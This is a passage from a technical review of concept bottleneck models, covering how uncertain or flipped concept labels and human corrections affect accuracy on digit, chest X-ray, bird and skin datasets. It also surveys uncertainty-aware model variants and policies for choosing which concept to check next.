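Picture shows a 1:  concept value drawn at random from 1 − δ to 1
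```

The program then blends each picture with a digit of the other kind in proportion to its concept value, so a 0 with a value of 0.3 becomes 70% "0" and 30% "1". At δ = 0 everything is certain, and at δ = 1 the values carry no information about the digits.

Models trained at δ = 0 lost much of the benefit of corrections even when the corrections were only slightly uncertain. The loss grew with δ and was sharp for CEMs at δ = 0.6. This could happen, for example, if the label predictor has learned to add up the ten values. At δ = 0.4, a picture of a 0 gets a value of 0.2 on average and a picture of a 1 gets 0.8. If three of the ten pictures show a 1, the 1s add about 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and the 0s add about 7 × 0.2 = 1.4. The total is about 3.8, so the model predicts 4 instead of 3.

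When δ is 0.5 or less, rounding the corrections in this example would still identify all ten digits, because every 0 has a value below one half and every 1 has a value above it. The simulated user is extremely underconfident, giving 0.3 for pictures that, by the task's definition, are never ones. When a user is underconfident, a forced yes-or-no answer can beat a stated probability, and here it would be perfect. When δ is above 0.5, the two ranges overlap. At δ = 0.6, one value in six is on the wrong side of one half, so the user is sometimes wrong as well as unsure. Raising δ also makes the pictures harder for the concept predictor. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on fully certain values can handle soft ones incorrectly, but not whether a calibrated user should state a probability or guess.

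In another version, the training data had concept labels for only half of the digits. The researchers gave the concept error less weight in training because the CBM was otherwise too inaccurate. Corrections then made the CBM less accurate, and uncertain corrections reduced its accuracy further. Leakage would explain this. The label depends on all ten digits, so a CBM with five concepts can only do well if its concept scores also carry information about the other five digits, and a correction erases that information. CEMs also lost accuracy as uncertainty grew, but Collins and colleagues considered them the safer choice when the concept list is incomplete. They used CEMs for most of the bird experiments.

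### Chest X-rays

For CheXpert, the models predicted "No Finding" from the other 13 labels. Collins and colleagues set "uncertain" labels to 0.5 and missing ones to 0, then added random uncertainty using the same rule as for the digits. They trained on a quarter of the training images. They took their test images from the original training collection, because the official test set has no "uncertain" labels. As with the digits, models trained without the added uncertainty benefited less from corrections as the corrections became more uncertain.

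They also ran a test without the random numbers, varying only the value that stood for "uncertain". Corrections worked better when this value was above 0. Their explanation is that entering 0 makes an uncertain finding look the same as an absent one.

This result may come from how CheXpert defines its "No Finding" label rather than from a medical benefit of uncertain corrections. A single "uncertain" mark for a disease rules out "No Finding", so any value that the model can distinguish from 0 reveals that the mark was there. The number may have worked as a flag and not as a degree of belief. A test with a diagnosis from outside the report, such as a biopsy result, would avoid this problem.

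### What training on uncertain labels restores

Training on soft labels recovered part of the lost benefit. On UMNIST, Collins and colleagues trained CEMs at several levels of δ and corrected half of the digits at several other levels. When the corrections had a δ of 0.4 or 0.6, models trained at 0.2 or 0.4 outperformed a model trained on labels with no uncertainty. The training level did not have to match the user's, which matters because a developer won't know in advance how unsure users will be. Training at very high levels of δ hurt performance.

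The adding-up example shows why there might be a best level. With n ones among the ten pictures, the values add up on average to

total = n(1 − δ) + 5δ

A label predictor trained on data with δ = 0.4 can reverse this by subtracting 2 and dividing by 0.6, which turns 3.8 back into 3. But if a user who is certain enters three ones and seven zeros, the total is already 3, and the same adjustment wrongly lowers it to 1.67, which rounds to 2. As δ approaches 1, the average values for ones and zeros converge, until the original total can't be recovered.

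Training with random uncertainty also helped on CheXpert. But when the researchers used only the original "uncertain" labels, the value they assigned to them in training made little difference. They attributed this partly to these labels being rare, at about 5% of all annotations.

### Confidence words for birds

The bird experiments used uncertainty expressed by real people, starting with the confidence words in the original CUB annotations. The researchers had to convert each word into a number. For example, if "probably" stands for 0.7, an attribute marked "probably" present gets 0.7 and one marked "probably" absent gets 0.3.

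The researchers chose which concept to correct next in two ways. "Random" picks an uncorrected concept at random. "Skyline" uses the correct species and the answers the person would give to test each remaining concept, then picks the one that most raises the model's probability for the correct species. Nobody could use Skyline in practice, because it requires the species that the model is supposed to predict, but it estimates how much a good choice of concepts could achieve.

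For models trained on labels without uncertainty, changing the number assigned to "probably" changed accuracy, sometimes dramatically, under both Random and Skyline. The photographs and the annotators' words were the same in every run, so the entire difference came from the researchers' choice of number. A hospital system with a "probably" button would contain the same hidden setting. Its developers could estimate the number by checking how often clinicians' "probably" answers are right, although it may differ between findings.

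Accuracy also depended on whether the researchers interpreted annotators' uncertainty narrowly or broadly. The broad interpretation, which gives every rejected option some probability, could make corrections much less helpful. If a model's training data lists one beak shape per bird, it contains no examples in which every shape has some probability. Collins and colleagues suspect that the broad interpretation made annotators look less confident than they were.

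The model was markedly more accurate when the program entered the average of all annotations for a species instead of one person's answers about one photograph. Individual CUB annotations are sparse and noisy, and averaging removes much of the noise. But part of the improvement is circular, because nobody can look up a species' average without knowing the species. The medical equivalent would be to enter the typical findings of melanoma for a patient to find out whether she has melanoma. Averaging five dermatologists' answers about the same photograph would be a fair test, since it requires no knowledge of the diagnosis.

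Species averages do not raise this objection when used as training labels, because the species is known during training. Collins and colleagues measured robustness by the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of corrections. Training on uncertain labels improved this measure even in the hardest condition, where the corrections came from individual annotators and the researchers interpreted their uncertainty as broad. Training on species averages with a moderate level of uncertainty worked well for both individual and averaged corrections.

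An average can reflect variation within a species as well as annotators' doubt. If the males are red and the females brown, "red" may average 0.5 even though every annotator was certain. A model trained on that 0.5 learns how much the species varies, which is useful for identifying birds but is little help in deciding how to treat a hesitant user.

### Probabilities from real people

In the CUB-S tests, annotators had entered a probability for each option, so there was no need to guess what "probably" means. The models still handled these corrections poorly. Some corrections changed the predicted species from wrong to right, and others did the reverse. Training on the older CUB confidence words reduced the loss in some cases but did not eliminate it.

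Under Skyline, accuracy rose quickly over the first few corrections and fell over the last ones. It fell because Skyline keeps correcting the best remaining concept even after the helpful ones are gone, when another correction may lower accuracy. A user who could stop after the first few corrections would have kept the gain. Skyline also evaluates only one correction at a time, so it can miss pairs of corrections that help only when made together.

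Some concepts tended to come last, including the colour of the upperparts, for which the annotators' total probabilities had also varied widely. The most useful concepts differed between models that had learned from certain labels and those that had learned from uncertain ones, so a developer could not reuse one list of good questions for every model.

Some of the harm may come from the usual filter that reduces CUB to 112 attributes. Collins and colleagues found that people assigned a substantial share of their probability to attributes that this filter removes. If someone is sure, and right, that a wing is a colour the filter removed, the model receives a zero for every colour it does include.

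The test is also small, with at most 178 photographs, and was deliberately weighted towards images the models had misclassified. Corrections therefore had more mistakes to fix and fewer right answers to spoil than they would on ordinary images, so the balance between helpful and harmful corrections could be quite different in routine use.

Gonville & Caius College (2023) wrote in a news item about the study that people "cause the overall performance of these hybrid systems to drop". This is true compared with a perfect expert, but the first corrections under Skyline did improve accuracy. For software design, it matters more how two ways of recording the same person's answer compare. None of these bird experiments compared the CUB-S annotators' probabilities with "present" or "absent" answers from the same people about the same attributes. The results show that probabilities given by real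 people can cause errors in current models, but not that forced answers would cause fewer.

Matthew Barker, one of the researchers, said in the University of Cambridge article that the work "raised more questions than it answered".

### When the training labels are wrong

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong concept labels, such as a 1 for a striped wing when the wing isn't striped, rather than uncertain ones, such as a 0.6 when the wing is hidden. They flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability, from "present" to "absent" or the reverse, and trained standard CBMs on the altered data. Changing species labels at the same rate as well did only slightly more damage than changing concept labels alone.

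The two kinds of label are more closely related than they look. The usual measure of error on a concept is cross-entropy, where c is the training label and p the model's probability:

loss = −[ c·ln(p) + (1 − c)·ln(1 − p) ]

This is linear in c. If 20% of the "present" labels for a concept become "absent", the average loss is −[0.8·ln(p) + 0.2·ln(1 − p)]. A soft label of 0.8 gives the same loss, so on average both push the concept predictor towards 0.8. But with flipped labels, one in five of these images has a confidently wrong label that a large network can memorise. A fixed 0.8 also carries less information than real soft labels could, since a careful annotator would give 0.5 to the hidden wing and 1 to the visible one. The equivalence does not hold for a label predictor that learns directly from the annotated lists, as in Park and colleagues' main experiments.

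On CUB, the damage was severe. The last column gives the accuracy after a perfect expert had corrected every concept.

| Training labels flipped | Concepts predicted correctly | Species accuracy before corrections | Species accuracy after all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
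| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Park and colleagues conclude that noise limits what corrections can achieve, and the last column supports this. After full correction, the concept predictor no longer affects the result, so the fall from 99.8% to 53.1% comes from a label predictor that learned from faulty data. Clinicians could not repair this by examining the image more carefully. But the gain from corrections grew from 25.5 points with clean labels to 66.1 points with 30% flipped, because the uncorrected model was so poor. Noisy labels therefore make corrections more necessary and, up to a point, more valuable, provided that someone makes them all.

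Corrections also have to be accurate. When Park and colleagues deliberately entered wrong ones, a few mistakes did little harm to models trained on clean labels but much more to models trained on noisy labels.

Noise also weakened the link between the concepts and their names. A score for how closely the model's internal representations match the true concepts fell from 84.3% to 58.4% when 40% of labels were flipped. The weights also became harder to interpret. A grey back had been one of the most influential attributes for identifying Le Conte's sparrow, but it had very little influence with 40% noise.

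### Which concepts suffer most

The share of concepts predicted correctly makes a model look more reliable than it is. With 40% of labels flipped, that share was still 85.4%, but the errors were concentrated in a minority of concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts were. Accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all susceptible.

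They suggest that susceptible concepts may be more ambiguous, and that noise hides rare ones. Arithmetic supports the second explanation. If a finding is present in 10 of every 100 images and 20% of the labels flip, 8 of the 10 true "present" labels remain, but 18 of the 90 "absent" labels become "present". Of the 26 images now labelled "present", 69% don't show the finding. If 40% of the labels flip, the figure is 86%. Many important medical findings are rare, so an error rate that would be tolerable for a common finding could make a rare one almost impossible to learn.

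Random flips imitate human error only crudely, however. Radiologists make more mistakes on faint spurs than on obvious ones, and they may miss a finding far more often than they report one that isn't there. Park and colleagues also tried flipping only related concepts, such as the colours of a wing, and the model's accuracy fell in much the same way. They did not test labels on which real annotators had disagreed.

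### What the remedy recovers

Park and colleagues proposed training the model with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights at which small changes would barely increase the error. They also proposed correcting the concepts the model was least certain about first. The table shows species accuracy before any corrections and after ten.

| Training and order of corrections | 20% flipped: before | After ten | 40% flipped: before | After ten |
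|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, random order | 50.3% | 62.1% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Standard, most uncertain first | 50.3% | 82.0% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| SAM, random order | 54.2% | 65.6% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| SAM, most uncertain first | 54.2% | 85.1% | 5.0% | 12.4% |

At 20% noise, ten well-chosen corrections raised accuracy above the 74.3% that a model trained on clean data reaches without corrections. Choosing the order of corrections added about 20 points and SAM about 3, so most of the gain depended on asking the right questions of an expert who makes no mistakes. At 40% noise, neither change restored the model's accuracy. The method also requires the model's uncertainty to be well calibrated, which the researchers list as a limitation when data are scarce or unbalanced, as they often are in medicine.

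SAM still did better than label smoothing, which moves every training label a fixed distance towards the middle. In a separate comparison at 20% noise, SAM gave 50.4% accuracy and label smoothing gave 46.8%. This is some evidence that soft labels need to reflect real differences between images to be of much use.

With 40% of labels flipped, a jointly trained CBM still identified 50.1% of birds, compared with 4.0% for the independently trained version. But it predicted only 57.3% of concepts correctly, when random guessing between "present" and "absent" would get 50%. It must have passed information about the species through concept scores that no longer matched their names. In a medical setting, a developer who checked only the final accuracy would prefer the jointly trained model, and a clinician would then see findings that were often wrong.

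### Other work on doubtful labels

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, point out that labels can become wrong even if the annotators made no mistakes. Developers usually crop training images at random to get more variety, and a crop can remove the tail from an image labeled "striped tail". They change the training loss to treat the annotation as better than a concept value sampled from the model's own prediction, but not necessarily correct. If the annotation and the sample agree, the model doesn't change.

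If the model gives the annotated value a probability of π, the standard loss pushes it towards the annotation with a strength proportional to 1 − π. The new loss multiplies this by 1 − π again. When π is 0.9, the push shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, but when π is 0.1, it shrinks only from 0.9 to 0.81. By this formula, the new loss weakens the push proportionally least when the model strongly and rightly disagrees with a faulty annotation. Still, Penaloza and colleagues report better results than with the standard loss on three real datasets, both with and without added noise.

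Language models are a newer source of doubtful labels. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to annotate each bird species using the CUB attributes. By their measure, its answers matched the human labels 21.8% of the time, yet a CBM trained on them identified 68.5% of birds, about 6 percentage points fewer than with human labels. Randomly flipping labels reduced accuracy far more, even at much lower error rates, probably because ChatGPT made the same errors for every bird of a species, so the species remained distinguishable. A model trained on ChatGPT's labels could still respond badly to corrections, because a person who enters the true attributes would be using the words differently from the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes measuring the uncertainty of machine-made annotations and using it in training.

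None of these studies repeats the experiments with uncertain human corrections. Collins and colleagues' project page provides the CUB-S data but lists the experiment code as forthcoming.

In the closest later test with real human doubt, Chatterjee and colleagues found that language models identified birds more accurately when told how sure the annotator had been of each attribute. The test avoided two difficulties of the earlier bird experiments. The models received "probably" as a word, so nobody had to choose a number for it, and the lists contained only attributes marked as present, so nobody had to spread the doubt over rejected options. Because only the doubt differed between conditions, the test comes closer to showing whether recording doubt is worthwhile. However, the language models were not CBMs, and the test involved no corrections.

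The same study also tested whether the annotators' certainty about the attributes could predict which birds a model would identify correctly. It could not do so reliably, scoring 0.56 for one model and 0.47 for another on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The confidence words were still useful for determining which attributes the models should rely on.

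## Models that estimate their own uncertainty about concepts

In the experiments so far, the uncertainty came from people or from random numbers. A CBM also has its own uncertainty, reflected in the probability it gives each concept, but a single probability cannot show why the model is unsure. Suppose a model gives "nodule" a probability of 0.5 on two skin photographs. The first was taken from directly above, so it doesn't show the lesion's height. The second clearly shows a tall lesion from the side, but the training data contained few side views.

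A dermatologist can enter "present" for the photograph taken from the side, but for the one taken from above she would have to measure the lesion or take another picture.

The two photographs get the same score because of how the model learns. Training pushes a sigmoid output towards the share of similar training images that show the finding. If half of the lesions photographed from above were nodules, 0.5 is the right output. If the training data contained few similar images, the output is an extrapolation and could as easily be 0.98 as 0.5. *Evidential Machine Learning* (Denœux, 2026) makes the same point about finding tumours in scans, where probabilistic classifiers do not distinguish an ambiguous spot from a patient unlike any in the training data. Formulas such as p(1 − p) don't help because they give every 0.5 the same value, so the model has to output at least one more number per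 concept.

### Concepts as probability distributions

Researchers developed the first models of this kind in 2023 and 2024. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, were concerned with photographs in which a concept is hard to see, for example because the bird's tail is outside the frame. Their model, ProbCBM, represents each concept by a cloud of possible vectors:

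1. For each concept, the network outputs a mean vector and a variance for each of its dimensions. Together these define a normal distribution.
2. The model draws sample vectors z from that distribution.
3. Each concept has two learned reference points, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". A sample's probability depends on which point is closer: p(z) = sigmoid(a · (‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖)), where a is a learned positive number.
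4. The average over the samples is the concept's probability, and the geometric mean of the variances is its uncertainty.

In a one-dimensional case with reference points at −1 and 1 and a = 2, if all the samples for one photograph lie close to 0, each has a probability of about 0.5. If half the samples for another photograph lie at 0.5 and half at −0.5, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, which also average 0.5. The probability is the same for both photographs, but the uncertainty is much higher for the second.

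Kim and colleagues describe this approach as mainly capturing aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data itself. It is less suited to detecting uncertainty caused by gaps in the training data, because the network that predicts the variances is trained on the same images, so its variances for an unfamiliar image are also extrapolations.

The evidence on how well ProbCBM detects ambiguity is mixed. Chatterjee and colleagues report that its uncertainty rose on bird and animal photographs when something hid the relevant part of the image, and that higher uncertainty went with lower accuracy. But in randomly chosen test images, Penaloza and colleagues found that ProbCBM often gave low uncertainty to visibly unclear concepts, though they caution that these examples are limited in scope. For their own model, they measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), which can't separate the two skin photographs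 either.

### Letting one correction update related concepts

Like a standard CBM, ProbCBM doesn't update its estimate of joint space narrowing when a radiologist confirms a bone spur, because it treats the concepts' distributions as independent. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, addressed this by giving all the concepts one joint distribution. For each image, the network predicts a mean logit for every concept and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the logits vary together. When a person corrects concept 1, the standard formulas for a normal distribution update concept 2:

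```
new mean of logit 2      = μ2 + (Σ21 / Σ11) · (corrected logit 1 − μ1)
new variance of logit 2  = Σ22 − Σ21² / Σ11
```

When a person marks a concept as present, the software also needs a rule for how far to move that concept's logit. Koh and colleagues used a fixed percentile of the training data, but if the model's estimate was already beyond that percentile, the correction would move the related concepts in the wrong direction. Too large a shift overrides what the image shows about those concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore move the logit as far as a 99% confidence region allows, which is 2.58 standard deviations when a person corrects a single concept.

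Suppose a knee model gives narrowing a probability of 0.40, which is a logit of −0.41. The logits for narrowing and for a spur each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.7. When the radiologist confirms a spur, its logit rises by 2.58, so the logit for narrowing rises by 0.7 × 2.58 = 1.81, to 1.40, which is a probability of 0.80. The model then draws 0s and 1s for the uncorrected concepts, keeps the spur at 1 and averages the resulting diagnoses.

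Before any corrections, this model was about as accurate as its competitors on the CUB bird dataset. It scored 69.9%, compared with 67.7% for a CBM that uses rounded concept values. When a perfect expert made corrections, its accuracy rose faster than theirs over the first few, which are the ones a busy user is most likely to make. The comparison with the concept embedding model is less informative because the researchers trained that model without the random corrections it normally receives.

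The stochastic model's concept probabilities were also better calibrated, with an expected calibration error on birds of 1.85%, compared with 2.44% for the CBM and 3.25% for the concept embedding model. All three models are probably worse calibrated than this on doubtful attributes, because many of the attributes scored were obviously absent, as was also true for the human bird annotators.

A correction that affects related concepts can also spread a mistake. If the radiologist is wrong about the spur, the estimate of narrowing still rises from 0.40 to 0.80, and the diagnosis then uses two bad values. Letting her say that she is unsure therefore matters more in this model than in a standard CBM. A smaller shift in the spur's logit could represent her doubt, and narrowing would then rise by proportionally less. Vandenhirtz and colleagues did not test this and list user uncertainty as a topic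 for further research.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the joint distribution to "residual" information, which has no concept name. Correcting the spur concept then also updates any residual information statistically linked to spurs. In many leaky models, that information would stay the same. The paper converts a correction c into a probability with the formula (1 − c)·q₅ + c·q₉₅, where q₅ and q₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the model's scores for that concept. The formula can be used with intermediate values such as 0.6, but the paper describes it only for corrections of 0 or 1.

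### Evidence counts for skin findings

*Evidential Concept Embedding Models* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents a model for skin disease that comes closer to separating ambiguity from ignorance. For each concept, the network outputs two positive numbers, α and β, which represent the evidence for and against the finding. They are the parameters of a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible value of the concept's probability is. The mean of this distribution is α / (α + β), and the uncertainty is u = 2 / (α + β).

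| What the network found | α | β | Probability | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence either way | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Plenty of evidence, evenly split | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Plenty of evidence for the finding | 38 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Ideally, the unfamiliar side view would produce the first row, and the lesion seen from above would produce the second. But α and β are outputs of the network, not counts of similar training images, so the network could output large values for an image unlike any in its training data.

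Gao and colleagues tested the model on the SkinCon photographs and reported that it predicted concepts better than earlier models. They also used its uncertainty estimates to correct concept labels from an image-and-text model. A reviewer objected that the paper used only one dataset, and the researchers replied that they would consider others in future work.

*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examines whether this uncertainty can reveal annotation errors in the same collection. If so, a high u could mean that a label is wrong, even if the photograph is clear and of a familiar kind. According to the paper, removing duplicates also reduces the collection from 3,230 images to 2,217. If copies of a photograph are in both the training and test data, a model will seem more accurate than it would be on new patients. *Evidential Copula Concept Embedding Models* describes a more recent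 model that combines Beta distributions with a joint distribution over the concepts.

### Separate estimates for ambiguity and ignorance

Mukherjee (2026), in a talk titled *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models*, argues that most methods derive both kinds of uncertainty from the same predicted distribution, so the two estimates are strongly correlated. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, instead use a separate part of the network for each. Their model classifies text. For a restaurant review, the concepts are the quality of the food, the service, the ambiance and the noise level, and the label is the overall sentiment. It works as follows:

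1. A pretrained language model converts the review into a list of numbers.
2. Five small predictors, or "heads", each estimate a probability for every concept. They differ in size and in other settings, so that they don't all make the same mistakes.
3. The lowest and highest of the five probabilities form an interval, known as a credal set. The variance of the five is the epistemic uncertainty.
4. Another head estimates how ambiguous the review is about each concept. It learns this from the annotators' answers, and its output is the aleatoric uncertainty.
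5. A linear label predictor computes the label from the average of the five probabilities.

The label predictor can also use the interval. In the earlier knee example, if the heads' estimates for bone spurs range from 0.2 to 0.6, while narrowing stays at 0.9 and sclerosis at 0.5, the probability of disease ranges from 0.45 to 0.69. A radiologist could see that the model's uncertainty about spurs alone is enough to move that probability across 0.5.

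The heads should agree where the training data determines the answer and disagree elsewhere. This only works if they differ enough. When all five had the same settings, the correlation between their disagreement and the model's errors fell from 0.287 to 0.087. Even with different settings, the heads share one language model and one training set, so they can all be wrong with high confidence.

Even with separate heads, the two estimates could still rise and fall together because both start from the same numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues show that removing the ambiguity head barely affects the epistemic estimate. Measuring the correlation between the two estimates across reviews would be a more direct test, but the paper's metrics don't include it.

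### Comparing the estimates with people and with errors

The credal model's aleatoric estimate should be high where annotators had trouble, and its epistemic estimate should be high where the model is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues tested both with rank correlations, where 1 means two measures rank the cases identically and 0 means no relationship. The table compares the best version of the credal model with the best competing method for each dataset.

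| Text | Concepts | Aleatoric estimate and annotators' doubt: credal | Best competitor | Epistemic estimate and errors: credal | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 4 | 0.785 | 0.356 | 0.302 | 0.201 |
| Online posts, for hate speech (HateXplain) | 2 | 0.463 | 0.271 | 0.289 | 0.195 |
| Online comments, for emotions (GoEmotions) | 28 | 0.198 | 0.118 | 0.103 | 0.056 |
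| Film reviews (SST-2) | 20 | – | – | 0.361 | 0.274 |

The 0.785 for restaurant reviews is much higher than the other figures, partly because the ambiguity head, unlike the competing methods, learned from labels recording the annotators' doubt in the training reviews. When the researchers trained it without those labels, the correlation was 0.523, which is fairer to compare with the 0.356 for a CBM that relied on disagreement among several models. The improvement is still considerable, but only about two-fifths as large. SkinCon has one main annotator and therefore no disagreement to learn from, so a medical model trained on it would have to use the version without doubt labels.

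The epistemic results are weaker. Mukherjee and colleagues call correlations of about 0.3 moderate, and for emotions the best was only 0.103. Many errors therefore occur when the heads agree. The researchers also split the restaurant reviews at the median of each estimate. They describe the reviews where both estimates were low as safe to automate, although the model was right on only 78.8% of them. Accuracy was 56.6% when only the epistemic estimate was high and 85.7% when only the aleatoric one was, which supports the claim that the two estimates measure different things.

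For restaurant reviews, human "disagreement" is the share of annotators who answered "unknown" for a concept. If a review doesn't mention noise, everyone may answer "unknown", which counts as 100% disagreement although they agree completely. The annotators gave this answer 52% of the time. Reviews with a high aleatoric estimate averaged 4.2 words, compared with 12.1 for the others. The model may therefore have partly learned to detect whether a review mentions a concept. In medicine, this would be like identifying reports that don't mention the heart, rather than X-rays on which radiologists disagree about the heart's size.

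Agreement on individual concepts was modest. The researchers split the model's estimates and the annotators' "unknown" rates into high and low halves, then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa.

| Concept | Share of "unknown" answers | Rank correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 25% | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Service | 45% | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Ambiance | 63% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Noise | 76% | 0.83 | 0.61 |

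The average kappa was 0.47. Agreement was lowest for food, the concept that annotators could usually judge. A finding that is clear on most X-rays and doubtful on a few would resemble food more than noise, so the average may overstate agreement for such findings.

### Why correlation is not calibration

A model's uncertainty can correlate perfectly with human doubt and still differ greatly from it in size. For example, if a model predicts the share of radiologists who will be unsure about a spur on each film, its predictions can rise and fall in proportion to the actual shares and still be far from them.

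| Film | Radiologists who are unsure | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 70% |
| D | 60% | 80% |

The model ranks the films correctly (the rank correlation is 1), but its predictions are too high by 35 percentage points on average. A hospital could use the predictions to decide which films to send for a second reading first, but not to select films on which at least half the radiologists would be unsure, because the model predicts that for all four films.

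Mukherjee and colleagues report that the expected calibration error fell from 0.078 to 0.041 when the ambiguity head learned from annotators' answers. Their list of metrics doesn't include which of the model's outputs this error covers, so the drop doesn't show that the predicted ambiguity matches the share of annotators in doubt. To show that, they would have to compare the predicted ambiguity with this share case by case, as *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* recommends for a model's class probabilities.

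A model's uncertainty can perfectly match people's uncertainty even when the image is not ambiguous. If half of a group of trainees are unsure about a clear spur, a model that predicts 50% matches them, even though their doubt comes from inexperience. A model trained on their answers would present their epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric.

### Guarantees for concepts labelled by a language model

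*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, published in February 2026, deals with concept labels that no person has checked. A language model lists the typical features of each class (for example, a bird species). An object detector then searches each training image for the features of its class and gives every match a confidence score t. The method keeps a concept if t is at least 1 − λ, so a higher λ keeps more concepts.

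The method chooses λ using three losses, each of which measures a way in which the list of kept concepts could be poor:

- **Discriminability** is poor if the kept concepts match the image weakly compared with the concepts of other classes.
- **Coverage** is poor if some of the features listed for the class have no kept concept with a similar meaning.
- **Diversity** is poor if the kept concepts carry little of the variety in meaning found in the full list for the class.

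The user sets a limit α for each loss. The method then finds the smallest λ for which the average loss on N separate calibration images is at most

α − (1 − α) / N

With α = 0.2 and 1,000 images, the average must be no higher than 0.1992. The method finds a value of λ for each loss in this way and uses the largest of the three. The theorem guarantees that the expected value of each loss on a new image is then at most α. It assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration images and the new image would not change their joint probability. This holds for images drawn at random from one collection, but may not hold if the new image comes from a different hospital's scanner.

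Adding a false concept to the list can never break the guarantee, because all three losses fall or stay the same as the list grows. A kept concept may therefore be absent from the image. The guarantee also holds only on average over images, so the list for a particular image can be poor. The method needs to know an image's class to choose the candidate concepts, so the guarantee applies to labelling training data and not to findings in a patient whose diagnosis is unknown.

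In tests on CUB and two collections of everyday images, the average losses stayed within their limits. Accuracy on CUB was 75.5%, compared with 74.4% for the better of two earlier methods. The confidence scores come from the detector, and the method uses no human uncertainty. After applying the threshold, it converts the scores to 0s and 1s, so the final model doesn't learn which labels were doubtful.

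### Tests on medical images and with people

Only one of the five main models was tested on medical images, and none was tested with people making corrections.

| Model | Test data | Medical images? | Compared with human uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic CBM (2023) | Digits, birds, animals | No | No |
| Stochastic CBM (2024) | Synthetic data, birds, everyday images | No | No |
| Evidential model (2024) | Skin photographs | Yes | No |
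| Credal CBM (2026) | Four collections of text | No | Yes, with annotators' answers |
| Guarantees for machine labels (2026) | Birds, everyday images | No | No |

Researchers could make a first comparison with clinicians using the five radiologists' labels for the CheXpert test set. They could check whether a model's aleatoric estimate for atelectasis is highest on the 268 studies where the radiologists disagreed, and whether it matches the share of radiologists who saw the finding. The set is probably too small to also train an ambiguity head. To check the epistemic estimate, researchers could test the same model on X-rays from another hospital. The estimate should rise on unfamiliar images, even if every radiologist finds them easy to read.

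## Methods for choosing which concept to check and whose answer to use

A model's estimate of its own uncertainty can be used to decide which concepts a person should check. A radiologist may have time to check only two or three findings on a film, but SkinCon has 48 concepts and CUB has 112. An intervention policy is a rule for choosing which concept to check next. Since the radiologist's answer may be wrong, the software also needs a rule for choosing between her answer and the model's.

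### Rules for choosing the next concept

The simplest policy picks concepts at random, and researchers use it mainly as a baseline. Koh and colleagues used the same order for every patient when checking concepts on knee X-rays. Later policies choose concepts separately for each image, because a bone spur may be obvious on one X-ray and faint on another.

"Most uncertain first" picks the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. Sheth, Rahman and colleagues proposed an early uncertainty-based policy called SIUL in *Learning from uncertain concepts via test time interventions* (2022) and tested it on three image datasets and one tissue-sample dataset. "Largest expected effect" runs the label predictor twice for each concept, once with "present" and once with "absent". It then picks the concept whose answer would change the diagnosis most on average, weighting each answer by the probability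 the model gives it.

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* combines the two in a policy called CooP, short for Cooperative Prediction, and adds the cost of asking:

score = α · uncertainty + β · expected effect − γ · cost

The three quantities are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the developer tunes the weights α, β and γ on separate data. After each answer, the software recalculates the scores and asks about the highest-scoring remaining concept, stopping when the next question would exceed the budget. For chest X-rays, the researchers consulted domain experts and set the cost of each finding at 1, 3 or 10, depending on how hard it is to judge. Someone without medical training can see whether the patient has a support device, for instance, while other findings need a radiologist.

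### An example in which two policies disagree

This example uses the earlier knee model, with logit = −3 + 2.5·c1 + 2·c2 + c3 and a current disease probability of 0.45. The uncertainty column gives the entropy, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0 bits at a probability of 0 or 1.

| Finding | Model's probability | Uncertainty | Disease probability if absent | If present | Expected change |
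|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spurs | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Joint space narrowing | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Sclerosis | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

The expected change for bone spurs is 0.2 × (0.86 − 0.45) + 0.8 × (0.45 − 0.33) = 0.18. The radiologist would check the sclerosis under "most uncertain first" but the spurs under "largest expected effect", because finding a spur would nearly settle the diagnosis, even though the model gives it a low probability. Dividing each column by its largest value and adding the results gives spurs a score of 1.72 and sclerosis 1.69, so a slightly higher cost for checking spurs would reverse the choice.

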